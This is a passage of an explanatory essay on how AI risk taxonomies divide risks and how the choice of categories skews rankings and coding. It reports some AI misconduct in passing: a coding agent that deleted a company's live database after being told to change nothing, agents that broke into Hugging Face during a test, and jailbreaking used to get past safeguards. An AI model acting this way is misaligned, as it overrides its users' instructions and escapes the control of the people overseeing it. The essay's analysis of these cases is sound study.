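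Structure lies to the left of the causes on the bow-tie because it makes them more likely or weakens the barriers against them. A developer may cut short its safety tests because a rival is about to launch a product, and the failure that follows will look like an accident. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on the 2019 article, argues that structural risks therefore overlap with accidents and misuse, and that a category for risks in which structural causes are especially important would have vague boundaries. Structure seems more useful as an additional label than as a third category. Bengio and colleagues do not list it among their eight risks, and treat the pressure to put speed first as an obstacle to managing risk.

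"Accident" is an awkward category for harm caused by negligence. One contributor to the online discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risk, places negligence between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, points out that the Boeing 737 MAX incidents count as accidents, yet people still blame Boeing. A ministry that has to assign liability would need to divide accidents further.

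### Accountability and intent

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell do this in TASRA, their 2023 taxonomy of AI risks large enough to harm a whole society. They divide risks by who is responsible and what those people intended. An analyst works through a series of questions:

- Did many separate groups create the AI, so that nobody in particular is accountable? If so, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
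- Did identifiable creators expect it to have little effect on society? Harm from a prototype that leaks out of a laboratory, for example, is "bigger than expected".
- Did they expect a large effect, but a good one? Then the harm is "worse than expected".
- Did they foresee the harm and allow it as a side effect of making money or gaining influence? Critch and Russell call this wilful indifference.
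- Did someone intend the harm? Then it is criminal or state weaponisation, depending on who did it.

These questions concern the people behind the causes, at the far left of the bow-tie diagram. Critch and Russell observe that most technical papers on risks of this size focus on a single misaligned system. But harm can also come from several systems interacting, or from the misuse of a system that does what its designers wanted. Their first type covers the interactions, which the split between accident and misuse has no separate category for.

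The answers are useful to a court, because "worse than expected" and "wilful indifference" call for different penalties. They are much harder to use until an investigation shows what the developer's managers knew.

### Impact

Officials can often see the damage before they know who is to blame, which is an argument for sorting by consequence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes this approach. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and its report divides AI risks into five areas:

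| Area | Main impact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and criminal risks | Direct harm to people, organisations and public order | Criminals use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials |
| Information integrity risks | Less reliable information and less public trust | A deepfake video claims that a candidate has withdrawn from Ireland's 2025 presidential election |
| Critical system risks | Instability in infrastructure, public services and important decisions | An AI supplier fails and disrupts several banks at once |
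| Social cognition and structural risks | Slow changes in jobs, education and independent judgement | Pupils lose access to an AI tutor and do about 17% worse in exams than pupils who never used one |
| Catastrophic and existential risks | Widespread, severe harm that is difficult to reverse | People lose control of a highly autonomous system |

Bengio and colleagues would put the first two examples under malicious use, because both involve people who faked a voice or a face to deceive. The World Internet Conference, which sorts by impact, separates them because the fake voices threaten the accounts and money of particular victims, while the fake video misleads a whole electorate.

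The division mixes impact and cause, since "misuse" names a cause. Critical system risks include instability from errors, operational failures and malicious attacks alike, so a criminal's use of AI to shut down a hospital's computers fits both headings. The Conference acknowledges that one incident often involves several areas, and intends the headings to identify the primary impact.

Sorting risks by impact also doesn't show whether AI caused the impact. The Conference cites a Bank of Korea study which found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs lost in industries with high exposure to AI. But firms also changed how they hire in those years, and the study cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the hiring changes. An official could file the whole decline under social cognition and structural risks without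 knowing how much of it AI caused.

The Conference considers the evidence of actual harm strongest for the first three areas, but its advice depends on the situation rather than the area. It recommends a rapid response for harms that spread quickly but stay local, such as a new scam, and long-term monitoring for slow, widespread harms. For urgent harms that would be hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment and a way to shut the system down. It considers routine management enough for the rest. The report does not examine military uses, so it offers little guidance on the nuclear example that fit neither the accident nor the misuse heading.

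### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

An analyst can also divide each risk into components instead of putting it in a single category. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, the Federation of American Scientists' May 2026 briefing book for policymakers, divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, a division borrowed from national security, where it is common. "Threat" means who acts and why, much as it does in computer security. Vulnerabilities include weak institutions as well as technical faults, and consequences include how long the harm lasts.

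In the book's example of a cyberattack, the threat is a state or criminal group that already wants to attack and can now write attack software faster and with less expertise. The vulnerabilities are complex networks and staff who believe a convincing message. The consequences may spread from one breach to other systems, disrupt infrastructure and increase the risk that rival states misread what is happening. The three components appear from left to right on the bow-tie, with vulnerabilities roughly where barriers are missing or weak.

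This division is useful for choosing remedies. The Federation says some of its recommendations reduce the threat, while others reduce vulnerability, consequence, or uncertainty about all three. For example, restricting access to a dangerous model would reduce the threat, and backup systems in hospitals would limit the consequences of a successful attack. But the three components don't work as agenda headings, because every risk would fall under all three.

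It also fits some AI risks better than others. "Who acts and why" suits risks that involve an attacker, and the book's examples of actors range from governments to terrorist groups. It suits the contract-drafting software less well, because the law firms that stop hiring are not attackers. People who agree on the components may still disagree about the response. The Federation notes that someone who thinks AI is mostly hype will consider the cyber risk overrated, while someone who expects superintelligence may want revolutionary regulation.

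### Degree

Most taxonomies list loss of control as a single risk, but the term can cover anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to the end of humanity. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, divides this risk by degree and finds that even the most widely negotiated definitions differ. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the *International AI Safety Report* refers to systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

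Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a coding system that wiped a company's live database after its user told it to change nothing. This could count as loss of control under the EU definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but it would not under the other, because regaining control was simple. Older industries have no agreed meaning for the term either. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft departs from its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

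They therefore looked at the scenarios people describe when writing about losing control of AI. From 130 works by universities, think tanks and government agencies, they kept passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause some outcome and that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. This left 40 scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The rest include pandemics, a major war and failures of critical infrastructure.

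Stix and colleagues sort by severity, which is how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun. This gives three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as harm can be, as in human extinction.

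The boundary between the first two is $1.4 billion of damage. It comes from an American national risk assessment of 2011, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation. They place damage on a scale from 0 to 100 with the formula

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10}(\text{damage in dollars})}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

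so that $550 trillion, their figure for extinction, scores 100 and $1.4 billion scores 62. Because the scale is logarithmic, damage ten times as large adds only about seven points.

Stix and colleagues could not estimate persistence separately from severity, so they used the same dollar figure for both axes of the graph, and every scenario falls on the diagonal. A very costly disaster that ends in a day would look the same as one that costs as much over ten years. They acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect measure and invite others to refine it.

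The least costly of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues took from the literature would cost about $30 billion, which is too much to count as a deviation by their standard. The literature they reviewed therefore contains no concrete example of a deviation, the degree that governments are likely to meet first. In bow-tie terms, Stix and colleagues place one event at the knot and measure the extent of the resulting harm, which belongs on the right-hand side. Their advice concerns the left-hand side. They recommend controlling where an AI system works, which tools and resources it can reach and what it may do with them, because researchers understand these better than the system's capabilities and tendencies.

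### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Officials who want to compare all these schemes can start with the database described in *The AI Risk Repository*. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected published classifications of AI risk and built a common scheme for them. They searched academic databases and used rules fixed in advance to decide which documents to include. They also asked the people who had written those documents what was missing, and followed citations in both directions. They copied each risk into the database with a quotation and page number so that anyone can check the source.

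The first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, released in August 2024, contained about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), three further releases brought the total to more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks by December 2025. Each framework's entries are counted separately, so a danger that ten frameworks describe appears ten times. Some frameworks contribute far more entries than others. The December 2024 release added about 300 risks from 13 frameworks, an average of about 23 each, while the next added about 600 from nine, an average of about 67 each. A few detailed catalogues can therefore change the percentages considerably.

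The team sorted the entries using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They started with the existing classification that best suited their purpose and tried to place every risk in it. When a risk did not fit, they changed a category, added one or rearranged the structure, and repeated this until the scheme worked for the whole database. They coded each risk as its source presented it.

The team ended up with two taxonomies because some frameworks had broad causal headings, such as diffusion of responsibility, while others had narrower ones, such as noisy training data, and the team could not map one kind onto the other. The causal taxonomy gives every risk three labels. The percentages here and in the next table cover the 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks that the database held in spring 2025.

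| Label | Share of risks |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | AI 41%, human 39%, other or ambiguous 20% |
| Intent: whether the outcome was expected from pursuing a goal | Intentional 34%, unintentional 35%, not specified 31% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, not specified 25% |

This taxonomy sorts risks by their causes, the left side of the bow-tie. Its three labels with three values each allow 27 combinations, so it can separate cases that a single heading would merge. For example, a chatbot that insults users because it learned from abusive text can get different labels from one that a prankster has provoked. The last value in each row also matters to governments, because the descriptions of nearly a third of the published risks omit whether anyone intended the outcome. An official could not use those risks to assign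 responsibility without further work.

The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The figures in the middle column are shares of all the risks in the database.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (6%); exposure to toxic content (8%); unequal performance across groups (1%) | 15% | 70% |
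| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy (5%); security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them (7%) | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information (3%); pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality (1%) | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (6%); cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (5%); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (5%) | 16% | 71% |
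| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use (4%); loss of human agency and autonomy (3%) | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits (4%); inequality and worse jobs (3%); devaluation of human effort (2%); competitive dynamics (1%); governance failure (4%); environmental harm (4%) | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones (7%); dangerous capabilities (4%); lack of capability or robustness (9%); lack of transparency (3%); AI welfare and rights (under 1%); multi-agent risks (3%) | 26% | 75% |

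These domains mix several parts of the bow-tie. Malicious actors are causes, a dangerous capability is a hazard, governance failure is a missing barrier, and worse jobs are a consequence. A single case can therefore pass through several subdomains between cause and harm. This is acceptable in a database that people search by topic, but officials who added up losses by domain would double count.

The shares measure how much people have written about each risk, not how dangerous it is. They also depend on whether one counts risks or documents. Toxic content accounts for 8% of the risks and unfair discrimination for only 6%, but 63% of the documents mention unfair discrimination and 33% mention toxic content, evidently because a few documents split toxic content into many separate risks. Experts have since rated the 24 subdomains in a Delphi study, and their ratings are a better guide to seriousness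 than the number of entries.

The most thorough document covered 19 of the 24 subdomains and the average was eight, so a government that adopted one typical framework would miss about two-thirds of them. Only 3% of documents covered AI welfare and rights, and 5% covered multi-agent risks, which come from AI systems interacting. These gaps are the best reason to consult the repository before choosing a national scheme.

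The MIT AI Risk Repository numbers two subdomains differently in its paper and on its website, so it is safer to cite subdomains by name than by number. In the paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. The website, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses these two numbers.

### AI ethics and AI safety research

What a framework leaves out may depend on its writers' research field. AI ethics research has concentrated on injustice and existing harms, while AI safety research has tried to anticipate what more capable systems might do. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the two fields in 3,555 papers retrieved up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers come from the field's two main conferences. Safety research has no conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection and from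 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh developed a separate risk taxonomy for each field over three rounds of revision. One of them then read the titles and abstracts in random order and assigned each paper up to three specific categories, first from its own field's taxonomy and then from both taxonomies combined.

| Field | Main categories | Specific categories |
|---|---|---|
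| AI ethics | Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious use; human-computer interaction harms; automation, access and environmental harms | 60 |
| AI safety | Noise and outliers; domain-specific risks; lack of monitoring; lack of control enforcement; unsafe exploration; system misspecification; adversarial attacks; non-stationary distributions | 56 |

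(The paper's text counts seven main safety categories, but its table lists these eight.)

Most of the ethics headings describe what happens to people, while most of the safety headings describe what goes wrong in a machine. The safety heading "non-stationary distributions", for example, means that the world has changed since the system learned from its data. On a bow-tie diagram, the ethics taxonomy is mostly on the right, with the consequences, and the safety taxonomy is mostly on the left, with the causes. The two fields can therefore study the same risk under headings that look unrelated. Unreliable benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) are a misinformation harm in the ethics taxonomy and a system misspecification in the safety taxonomy. Jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, is malicious use in the ethics taxonomy and an adversarial attack in the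 safety taxonomy.

By assigning categories from both taxonomies to each paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven shared concerns:

- AI systems that people cannot interpret or explain;
- wrong specifications of what a system should do or is able to do;
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce;
- inadequate governance;
- too little information about training data;
- data that change after training;
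- malicious use.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers still approach the subjects they share differently. On governance, ethics researchers focus mostly on who is liable, while safety researchers focus on keeping systems reliable throughout their working life. Other subjects appear almost exclusively in one field's papers, such as people's inability to appeal automated decisions in ethics and collusion between AI agents in safety.

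The researchers also had a language model score how far each paper engages with the other field and combines the two fields' concerns. It classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. People then checked 272 papers, and their agreement with the model was at first only fair to moderate. Agreement rose after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the later figure does not independently confirm the model's scores. But so many papers were classed as disengaged that moderate errors would hardly change the finding.

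The risk categories have weaker support, because one person assigned them and nobody repeated the work. The number of papers in each category also depends on the sample. "Bias in automated decision-making" appears 843 times in the coding, compared with 40 for new kinds of cyberattack and 21 for the design of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But half of the papers come from ethics conferences, one of which is largely about fairness. The overlaps are more useful to a government than the totals, because an official who consults only one field will receive a list that its experts consider reasonably complete, and may not notice that the other field has studied the same problem under another name.

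### The Hugging Face incident under four schemes

The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents shows how much an incident's classification depends on the way a taxonomy divides risks. Of the four schemes below, only the World Internet Conference's dates from after the incident, and its report cites the case under catastrophic and existential risks. The other three rows show where the incident would fall under each scheme's published definitions.

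| Scheme | Basis of division | Where the incident goes | What a minister might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Source | Malfunction, under reliability challenges | Developers need to make their agents more dependable |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity, intent and timing | AI, intentional, before deployment | Rules that begin when a product goes on sale come too late |
| World Internet Conference | Impact | Catastrophic and existential risks | The country needs strict tests and a way to shut systems down |
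| Stix and colleagues | Degree | Deviation | The company and its regulator can handle it |

The incident in the first row is fairly clearly a "malfunction" because no human directed the attack. It does not meet the report's definition of "loss of control", which seems the natural subheading, because people regained control. Bengio and colleagues had also written in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss. The remaining subheading, reliability, makes the incident sound like an ordinary software fault. A minister might then fund research to make agents more competent, although a more competent agent could have been harder to stop. The same minister could have called the incident loss of control under the EU definition, which requires only that people cannot reliably direct the model.

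The MIT labels are surprising because "intentional" means that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, even if no person wanted the harm. The agents broke in while pursuing a goal. If the coder regards OpenAI's staff as the cause instead, the labels become "human" and "unintentional". Heidy Khlaaf's objection that people had set the task and granted the access would support that reading. The timing label seems less open to dispute, provided that a test does not count as deployment. Only 13% of the risks in the database have that label, which suggests that writers on AI risk have paid relatively little attention to harm during testing.

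Both schemes in the last two rows deal with consequences, but they give opposite impressions of how serious the incident was. The World Internet Conference treats the break-in as evidence of what a more capable system might do. The playbook measures the damage done, and nothing reported so far suggests that it approached $1.4 billion. If the Conference's categories applied only to actual damage, the incident would fit better under critical system risks, since the agents affected real infrastructure. A minister who sees an entry under "catastrophic" should therefore ask whether it refers to damage that has occurred or to harm that a future system might cause.

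None of the four rows covers whether OpenAI was at fault. To judge that, an official would need Critch and Russell's questions, though the two had much larger harms in mind. The break-in resembles their example of a laboratory leak, which would put it in their "bigger than expected" category. If the company knew that its test environment was insecure and ran the test anyway, the break-in would be closer to wilful indifference.

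The last scheme in the table is probably the most dangerous to use alone, because classifying by damage gives every near miss a low score. It would also have classed the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, which foreshadowed the Three Mile Island accident, as a deviation.

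## How the choice of categories changes the conclusions

The Hugging Face break-in shows how one incident can move between categories. A whole ranking of risks can also change with the choice of categories. In 1986 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked 75 scientists and managers to compare the environmental threats the agency dealt with. According to a letter report on risk ranking by the National Research Council (2009), the group sorted the threats into 31 problem areas and rated each one low, medium or high for cancer, other illness, ecological damage and effects on "welfare".

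EPA's regional offices and many states and cities ran similar exercises. Konisky (1999), in *Comparative Risk Projects*, counted more than 40, and no two used exactly the same list of problems. Some differences reflected local conditions. Minnesota ranked feedlots, for example, and Arizona ranked valley fever, a fungal infection. But the organisers also defined shared problems differently. If a neighbouring state ranked air pollution lower, an official could not tell whether that state had cleaner air or had just defined the category more narrowly.

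### Tests for a set of categories

An agency cannot rank thousands of hazards one at a time, so it has to group them first. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000), in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, argue that this grouping requires value choices, which can have important effects on the ranking. They want categories to be exhaustive, so that nobody overlooks a relevant risk, and mutually exclusive, so that nobody counts a risk twice. They also want the categories to be homogeneous, meaning that people can judge every category on the same attributes.

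Lundberg and Willis (2015), in *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*, point out that a comparison based only on expected casualties will make cyberattacks look minor, and one that omits environmental damage will make oil spills look minor. An AI register that counted only deaths would similarly rank voice-cloning fraud near the bottom.

The National Research Council adopted these criteria when it advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on ranking its products. It added that the categories should suit the agency's structure, legal mandates and activities, and that a group can usually rank 15 to 30 categories. A taxonomy that also has to support laws and statistics must meet a few more criteria.

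| Test | How a set of categories can fail it |
|---|---|
| One basis of division at each level | The headings are "cyberattacks", "hospitals" and "financial loss": an event, a sector and a consequence |
| No overlap | A cyberattack on a hospital counts once as a crime and again as a health service failure |
| Full coverage | A list of misuse and malfunction has no place for jobs lost to AI that works well |
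| Similar breadth | "Fraud with cloned voices" stands beside "all other harm to consumers" |
| Coder agreement | Two clerks read the same incident report and choose different headings |
| Room for additions | A list written for chatbots has no heading for agents, so clerks file their incidents under "other" |

EPA's 1987 list failed the first two tests. According to Konisky, EPA staff defined the problem areas by how Congress had written the laws and how the agency had organised its programmes. This made the results easy to compare with budgets. But the agency's Science Advisory Board objected in 1990 that the list compared pollutants, sources of pollution and the people exposed to it, and did not deal with double counting. For example, if waste from a mine contaminates a town's water, the harm could count under both mining waste and drinking water. Many later projects still used the list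 as their model.

The 28 categories in the FDA's draft list mostly followed the agency's five product centres and varied widely in breadth. One was "processed food" and another was "patient cables and lead wires". The National Research Council warned that such different levels of detail could obscure the value of the ranking. Processed food would probably outrank the cables simply because almost everyone eats it, which would do little to help the FDA decide where to send its inspectors.

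Any list of risks with an "other" category has full coverage, but a large "other" category, like those in the causal taxonomy of Slattery and colleagues, doesn't show which risks it contains.

### Why there is no single correct set

The tests conflict with one another, and how much each one matters depends on the purpose. Lundberg and Willis note that the US Department of Homeland Security divides risks by target in a programme for border zones, by city in one for urban areas, by sector in its infrastructure plan and by hazard in its planning scenarios. A bomb at a Chicago railway station would fit into at least three of these schemes. Each is used to answer a different question, and Lundberg and Willis conclude that no approach is universally correct.

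Morgan and colleagues advise most agencies to begin with categories based on initiating events or on what enters the environment, and then modify them in light of other considerations. They recommend looking at several schemes and taking elements from each. Ideally, an agency would repeat the ranking with different categories and see which results stayed the same. They doubt that agencies have the resources or patience for this, but think that other groups in society might do it, and that independent rankings could be valuable in a democracy.

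Some schemes are still worse than others. A list that counts the same harm twice is defective whatever its purpose. But two lists can both pass the tests and lead to different conclusions.

### Lumping and splitting

Suppose a government asks its experts what kind of serious AI incident will happen first next year. They estimate a 15% chance that it will be misuse, a 30% chance that it will be a malfunction, and a 55% chance that no serious incident will happen that year. Only one incident can be first, so the chances for different kinds can be added together.

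The government has also decided that any risk above 10% needs an emergency plan. One official divides misuse into fraud (6%), cyberattacks (5%) and political manipulation (4%). Another divides malfunction into wrong medical advice (12%), wrongly refused benefits (11%) and failures of power or transport systems (7%).

| Register | Entries | Risks above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories whole | Misuse 15%; malfunction 30% | 2 |
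| Misuse divided | 6%, 5%, 4%; malfunction 30% | 1 |
| Malfunction divided | Misuse 15%; 12%, 11%, 7% | 3 |
| Both divided | 6%, 5%, 4%; 12%, 11%, 7% | 2 |

The experts' views are the same in every register, and every register passes the tests for overlap and coverage. But the number of "risks above 10%" is one, two or three, depending on the register. The first and last registers have the same number of these risks but lead to plans for different ones. Misuse is not on the last register's list of risks above 10%, although it is as likely as before.

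A department could therefore split its risk into smaller entries to avoid writing a plan, or merge entries to seek a larger budget. Usually, though, this isn't deliberate. Analysts tend to divide the risks they understand into many entries and leave the others whole, which risk analysts call the lamp-post effect. A country that followed the second register would know a lot about fraud but have no plan for it.

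The government could reduce the problem by specifying which level of category the threshold applies to, and by printing the total for each broad category beside its parts. It could also ask how likely a given amount of damage is from any cause, instead of counting risks.

Konisky also had to sort entries into common categories when combining 39 of the health rankings into a national top ten, because the projects had divided the problems differently. Where a state had split one problem into several entries, Konisky could use either the highest of their ratings or the average, and published a top ten for each rule. If a state rated radon high and two other indoor pollutants low, indoor air pollution would be a high risk under the "highest" rule and a fairly low one under the "average" rule.

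### How dividing a category changes people's estimates

In the example, the parts always add up to the whole. Real estimates often don't. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published a theory of this effect, which they called support theory. They proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and that a more detailed description of the same event usually brings more evidence to mind. If $s(A)$ is the support that a person finds for description $A$, the judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is

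$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

When $A$ covers exactly the same cases as $A_1$ and $A_2$ together, $s(A) \le s(A_1) + s(A_2)$ under the theory. "Unpacking" $A$ into its parts therefore tends to raise the probability people assign to it.

In one experiment, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%, but the estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The average for "unnatural causes" was 32%, but the estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. The estimates for the six narrower categories therefore totaled 126%, although the actual chances cannot add up to more than 100%.

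Over 90% of American deaths are from natural causes, so breaking each category into specific causes improved the estimate for natural deaths and made the estimate for unnatural deaths much worse. A committee can't assume that a more detailed list will make its estimates more accurate.

Leaving things off a list has an equally large effect. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how often each branch would be the cause. People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Those causes now belonged under "other", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. This is a problem for Kaplan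 and Garrick's proposal to estimate the probability of an "other" category, because people seem to set that probability too low.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen offered a further explanation in 2005, arguing that people start by giving every listed category equal probability and then adjust too little towards what they actually believe. They called this partition dependence because the result depends on how someone has divided up the possibilities. They found it in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

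Suppose a ministry official believes there is a 20% chance that the next serious AI incident will be misuse, but the official's answers on a form lie 30% of the way from that belief to an equal split across the form's boxes. If the form has two boxes, "misuse" and "everything else", an equal split gives misuse 50%, so the official's estimate is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 50%, or 29%. If the form has four boxes for kinds of misuse and one for everything else, an equal split gives misuse a total of 80%, and the estimate rises to 38%.

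Listing examples of a category can also make it seem less likely, if the examples are unusual. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave "death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" a lower probability than "death from disease". A list of AI risks that illustrates malfunction with three obscure faults might therefore lead people to underrate that risk.

Both problems can occur together. If the experts in the earlier example had rated the parts of misuse separately, they might have said 8%, 7% and 6%. The total would have risen from 15% to 21%, yet no entry would have reached 10%. The organiser could ask the experts to rate misuse as a whole, then rate its parts, and then reconcile the two. It would be better still to give two groups lists that are divided differently. If their rankings differ, the ministry will know that the list is part of the reason.

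### Cohen's kappa

So far the categories have had clear boundaries. In practice, someone has to read a description of an incident and decide which heading it belongs under, and another person might decide differently. The usual measure of coder agreement is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It corrects for the fact that two people who chose headings at random would sometimes agree:

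$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases the coders agree on, and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each coder uses each heading. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose clerks A and B each sort the same 100 incidents into misuse and malfunction.

| | B: misuse | B: malfunction | Total |
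|---|---|---|---|
| A: misuse | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: malfunction | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 30 incidents, so $p_o$ is 0.70. By chance, they would both choose misuse in 0.5 × 0.6 of cases and malfunction in 0.5 × 0.4, so $p_e$ is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. On a widely used scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, this is at the top of the "fair" range, just below "moderate". Landis and Koch described their divisions as arbitrary.

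In total, clerk A reports 50 cases of misuse and clerk B reports 60. If A codes this year's cases and B codes next year's, the official statistics will show a 20% rise in misuse even if nothing has changed. A minister might respond with a new criminal offence. With agreement this low, the government should not treat a change of that size as a trend unless the same people have coded both years or someone has recoded a sample.

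The problem is worse for rare categories. If each clerk finds five cases of loss of control among 100 incidents, but only one case is on both lists, they agree on that case and on the 91 that neither chose. Their raw agreement is 92%, but chance alone would produce 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.16. The annual figures don't show this disagreement because both clerks report the same total. A regulator would discover it only by asking for the files and finding that the two lists described mostly different events.

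Kappa depends on how common each category is, so values from different countries' incidents may not be comparable. It also measures only consistency, so two clerks told to file every incident involving a telephone under misuse would agree perfectly but learn nothing about causes. Kappa is probably most useful while the taxonomy is being drafted. In the table, B labels as misuse 20 incidents that A labels as malfunction, so the organisers should read those 20 reports. If most of them involve a user who tricked a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, the taxonomy needs a rule for that case.

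Few AI taxonomies come with such a test, and those with a single coder, like Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's, leave nothing to compare.

### Scope as a choice: an Indian taxonomy

The people who draw up a taxonomy have to decide which risks to include before they divide them into categories. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Ashoka University and not a government document, offers a taxonomy of AI safety risks for India that concentrates on education and lending. The researchers collected cases of harm, grouped them by shared features and arrived at 37 classes of risk.

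Working from Indian cases produced categories that an imported list would probably lack. One is caste bias, as when a credit model trained on the records of upper-caste city dwellers treats their habits as signs of a trustworthy borrower. The MIT repository would class this as unfair discrimination, so a count by category would not show it separately. Splitting a category can therefore make a group's losses visible, though it can also distort a ranking. Aggarwal and colleagues also want to count lost benefits as risks, as when a farming tool helps large landowners but doesn't reach smallholders with poor internet connections.

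They exclude six risks:

- superintelligent systems that escape human oversight;
- systems that pursue a badly specified goal and seize essential resources;
- so much synthetic media that people no longer share any facts;
- a decline in human thinking over decades;
- job losses across the whole economy;
- control of data and computing power by a few foreign countries, unless it causes an observable incident in an Indian system.

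Their reason is that these risks lie outside the "current empirical footprint" of India's digital public services. They agree that the risks merit serious inquiry.

A second rule defines a safety risk as one that a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce. No software update would restore jobs lost across an economy, so that risk fails both rules. Runaway optimisation fails only the first, because a new version could well correct a system's badly specified goal. The catastrophic risks are therefore missing from the list because they have not yet happened in India, and a government preparing for new dangers would need a different list.

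The taxonomy does not apply its exclusions consistently either. It has classes for unemployment, the centralisation of power, and dangerous capabilities, with the example of a model that explains how to design harmful biological compounds. An auditor could reasonably be unsure whether job losses are covered. The main headings also vary. The text has two, "social risks" and "frontier and socio-structural risks", while a summary table has five. Security and privacy come under social risks in the text but share a separate heading in the table. Aggarwal and colleagues mention several rounds of consensus building about which cases were safety risks, but give no figure for how often the researchers agreed beforehand.

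The classes also vary in breadth. Wrong or misleading output has nine classes and bias has six, while dangerous capabilities have one. If Fox and Clemen are right, a committee that used the list to estimate probabilities would assign too much probability to wrong output and too little to dangerous capabilities, even before considering any evidence.

A scope rule that depends on past incidents also goes out of date. The white paper appeared in February 2026, five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident did not occur in an Indian public service and involved nothing like superintelligence, so it does not refute the exclusion, but it does weaken "speculative" as a reason for it. Aggarwal and colleagues plan to add classes and retire obsolete ones as they study new sectors, and to keep a record of each version. Without that record, readers could mistake a fall in an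 old class for progress, because a new class usually takes cases from an old one.

The US Department of Homeland Security has dealt with scope more formally. Its *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, prepared by the RAND research institute, describes the choice of hazards as "inherently a subjective decision". RAND's team therefore wrote down screening questions about whether a hazard could have a significant impact, whether the department has a leading or major supporting role in reducing it, and whether it is an event or lasting phenomenon in its own right, rather than something like climate change that alters other hazards. The team also warned that leaving out a hazard, such as illegal fishing, does not indicate its priority in the budget. That warning is sensible, but a minister who sees only the final list won't read it, so the exclusions should appear on the same page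 as the categories.

### Values in the categories

In their 1999 book *Sorting Things Out*, the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this unavoidable and not bad in itself, but still an ethical choice. Once forms, databases and budgets depend on a classification, people stop noticing that anyone chose it.

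Their harshest case is apartheid South Africa, where officials assigned every person to a race and the label determined where that person could live and work. Close relatives sometimes received different labels. In a less extreme case, American nurses classified their own work because hospitals tended not to record or pay for tasks that had no name. More detailed categories made the work visible, but also made it easier for managers to monitor. People may therefore want a classification to include them and still have reason to fear how others will use it.

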